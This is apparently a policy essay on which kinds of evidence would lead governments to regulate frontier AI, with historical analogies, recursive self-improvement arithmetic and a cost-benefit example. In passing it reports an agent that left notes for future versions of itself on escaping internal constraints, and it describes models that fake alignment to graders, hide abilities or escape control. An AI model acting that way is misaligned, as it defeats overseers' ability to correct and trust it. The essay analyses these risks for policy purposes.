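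The closest parallel is the near miss at the Davis-Besse reactor, which did little harm and changed little in the industry. An incident like the one in July is somewhat more likely to produce a response, because the victim has its own reasons to report it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that companies face much less pressure to disclose incidents that stay inside their own systems. The known cases may therefore be a small and unrepresentative share of all incidents.

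Officials can investigate an accident they cannot repeat if the company keeps good records and has to hand them over. Compulsory reporting is therefore a natural first step, and a cheap one. In June, about a month before OpenAI disclosed the attack, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced a bill to require it. CNAS also recommends more funding for the federal testing centre, CAISI, which would be inexpensive too. It cites proposals of $59–100 million a year.

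Governments would probably adopt costly rules only after an incident that frightened the public. After the Three Mile Island accident, which caused no detectable deaths, nuclear regulators stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year. A government might similarly suspend new model releases if a model shut down a region's hospitals or electricity for several days without anyone having told it to attack anything.

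### Warnings from inside the companies

The employees who signed the July letter on pacing AI research can see models that outsiders cannot, which is a good reason to listen to them. But officials cannot check or reproduce their concerns. Even Einstein's 1939 warning about atomic bombs led Roosevelt to respond with only a committee and $6,000.

Adding a probability to the warning may not help much. Parry and colleagues found that virologists were the worst of their three groups at predicting the biology trial, although they probably knew the most about laboratory work. The median virologist expected 40% of the beginners with AI and 30% of those without it to finish the core tasks. Superforecasters expected 16% and 8%, much closer to the actual 5.2% and 6.6%. Only 17 virologists took part, and predicting a trial is a different task from predicting a catastrophe. Still, the result is a reason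 to be cautious about experts' estimates of events that nobody has observed.

Employees can offer more useful evidence when they know about a particular failure. Bert Dunn's 1978 memo described the exact sequence of errors that would melt a reactor core a year later, and his company could have checked it against the records from Davis-Besse. CNAS cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent left notes in the company's systems, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape internal constraints. An inspector could ask to see those notes. Staff warnings alone will probably persuade governments to fund only research, but they can direct investigators to evidence that would justify spending more.

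### Forecasts of AI that improves itself

Some researchers expect AI systems to do so much AI research that each generation arrives faster than the last. Suppose a company needs six months to build one generation, and each new generation shortens the work on the next to a fraction f of the time. The total time for a long series of generations approaches

6 × (1 + f + f² + …) = 6 / (1 − f) months,

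provided that f is less than 1. If f is 0.8, the total is 30 months, however many generations there are. If f is 0.9 it is 60 months, and if f is exactly 1 progress continues at a steady pace with no such limit. Real progress could not follow the formula for long, because experiments take time to run and factories take time to build. But the formula shows why informed people can disagree so widely. If a measurement put f at 0.9, give or take 0.1, it could not distinguish an explosion within 30 months from no acceleration at all.

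Physicists considering a bomb in 1940 faced a similar question, since a chain reaction grows only if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average. They could measure neutron behavior in a university laboratory, but the data needed to estimate f are mostly inside a few AI companies. According to CNAS, these companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones in early 2026.

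Until outsiders can examine those data, such forecasts are more like the tsunami forecast of 2002, which some seismologists disputed and TEPCO answered only with further study. The most direct precaution would be slowing or stopping the automated research, but nobody has established what that would cost. Governments could plausibly respond by paying for measurements and requiring companies to report how much of their research AI is doing. Those reports could eventually turn a disputed forecast into a calculation that a panel of scientists could check.

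### A disaster

Many people who follow AI policy assume governments will act after an AI system contributes to many deaths. Deaths in a government's own country would be the most powerful demonstration. In 1996, ten cases of a new brain disease led within two weeks to a ban on eating older British cattle.

Deaths in which AI played a part might be much harder to attribute than a disease that doctors had never seen. If a poisoner had consulted a chatbot, the chatbot's developer could argue that a library would have been just as useful. The clearest case would be an attack that the attackers plainly could not have managed alone, with records showing what the model contributed. Those records might not exist if the attackers had run an open model on their own computer.

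Costly limits would be politically possible after a disaster, but ministers would also have little time to choose a remedy. As after the asbestos film and Hurricane Katrina, a government would probably adopt whatever measure officials already had available, even if it did not fit the cause of the disaster.

### Why evidence of one danger does not carry over

AISI told the models in its test to break into a network. Their success is excellent evidence that they can hack, but hardly any evidence that they would do so without instructions, and no evidence that they could help someone make a pathogen. Results don't reliably carry over even within one field. In the biology studies, AI made beginners far more accurate on computer-based tasks but did not significantly increase the number who completed the work in a laboratory.

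Evidence of a danger also justifies only the remedies that address that danger. If a model can find flaws in a hospital's software, the hospital can repair them, and the developer can keep training larger models. To justify a limit on training, officials would need evidence that repairs could not keep up with the flaws models find, or that a larger model would pose a danger that no repair could address.

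American officials briefly tried to make a wider argument in May 2026, after Mythos had shown how well AI could find software flaws. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying a system in which developers would have to prove new models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". Bailey reports that Trump's chief of staff backed away from the idea the same evening. The order that Trump signed in June left testing voluntary but created a clearinghouse for software flaws, the measure closest to what Mythos had shown.

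Separate findings can still support each other if they are steps in the same argument. A model could escape its developers' control only if it were both able and inclined to break out. Hacking tests provide evidence about ability, and studies of reward-seeking provide evidence about inclination. The July incident showed both together on a small scale. An official who considers each result alone may miss how the findings support each other.

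### Dangers that nobody could demonstrate and survive

Some feared outcomes could not be demonstrated in full without causing the disaster itself. One is an AI system taking control of so many computers, or so much money or weaponry, that people could no longer switch it off. A system might also behave well only while people could correct it. Højmark and colleagues describe a possible case, a model that satisfies graders only to protect some other goal, and so has no reason to keep doing so once they lose power over it. Such a model could pass every test people gave it while they were still in charge.

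The MAUD Committee faced a milder version of this problem in 1941, because a piece of uranium below the critical mass would not explode. A government that insists on observed harm from such a danger has in effect decided not to act on it. However, people could also claim that an imaginary catastrophe is impossible to demonstrate, so officials need a way to tell real dangers from imaginary ones. The physicists measured the parts of the process they could test safely, then had other scientists check the calculation. AI researchers can similarly test whether a model can escape from a sealed computer, copy itself or hide its abilities, without waiting to see it do all three at once.

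People who expect a catastrophe reply, more optimistically, that governments could act before anyone dies. Ministers could wait for proof about asbestos, they argue, because other people were breathing it. An AI beyond human control would threaten ministers themselves, and once they understood that, they would take it as seriously as a hostile country. Governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had exploded one, and after the war both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted nuclear disarmament.

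The atomic bomb project supports only part of this argument. Roosevelt acted on a calculation, but his response was to build the weapon, and fear of a rival made him go faster. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on terms for disarmament. Personal danger does not always persuade politicians to pay for precautions either. COVID-19 put a British prime minister and an American president in hospital, yet Congress declined to fund the main plan against the next pandemic.

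The reply also depends on officials believing the threat is real. In 1941 British and American physicists both concluded that an atomic bomb would probably work. AI specialists have not reached similar agreement about loss of control. If they did, a government might well act before a disaster, though it might also decide to build the most powerful system first.

### A worked example: a 90-day review

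In the spring of 2026, Trump rejected a draft order that would have given the government 90 days to review a new model. Suppose Congress required developers to wait until such a review was over before releasing a frontier model.

The main cost would be delay. CNAS puts this year's projected spending on AI infrastructure by leading American companies at more than $700 billion. If investors expect to earn 8% a year, and the review postponed their earnings by a quarter of a year, it would cost about

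$700 billion × 0.08 × 0.25 = $14 billion a year.

This rough figure is too high if much of the equipment keeps earning money from older models, and too low if customers lose a lot by waiting. The testers' budget would be small in comparison.

If the review's only benefit were to halve the annual chance that AI helps someone cause a major outbreak, it would be worthwhile by the break-even formula when that chance would otherwise be above 14 / (0.5 × D), where D is the damage in billions of dollars. The threshold is 2.8% for an outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage and about 0.18% for one as costly as COVID-19, at $16 trillion.

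Parry and colleagues' forecasts estimate the true chance at a median of 0.3% if a future trial found no benefit from AI, and 0.7% if it found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. The difference of 0.4 percentage points is roughly the risk that AI would add in the second case. At that added risk, the review would break even if the average outbreak cost $7 trillion. Whether the review is worthwhile therefore depends on a quantity that nobody knows, even after an alarming trial. Supporters could fairly add the expected savings from fewer cyberattacks and a lower risk of losing control, while opponents could reply that no laboratory trial has yet found a fivefold benefit.

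No government in the eight cases imposed a cost of this size on an industry because of a calculation like this one. Governments that imposed costly limits had usually observed damage and identified a probable cause. For the 90-day review, that would mean at least one serious attack, probably in the country requiring the review, with records showing that a model had supplied what the attackers lacked. Developers would then ask whether 90 days of testing would have revealed the problem, as Japan's Supreme Court asked whether a sea wall would have held back the actual tsunami. They would also ask whether a milder measure would have been enough, and the first American asbestos ban failed on that question. A trial showing a fivefold benefit, with no attack, would more plausibly lead to further trials and a requirement that companies publish their own results.
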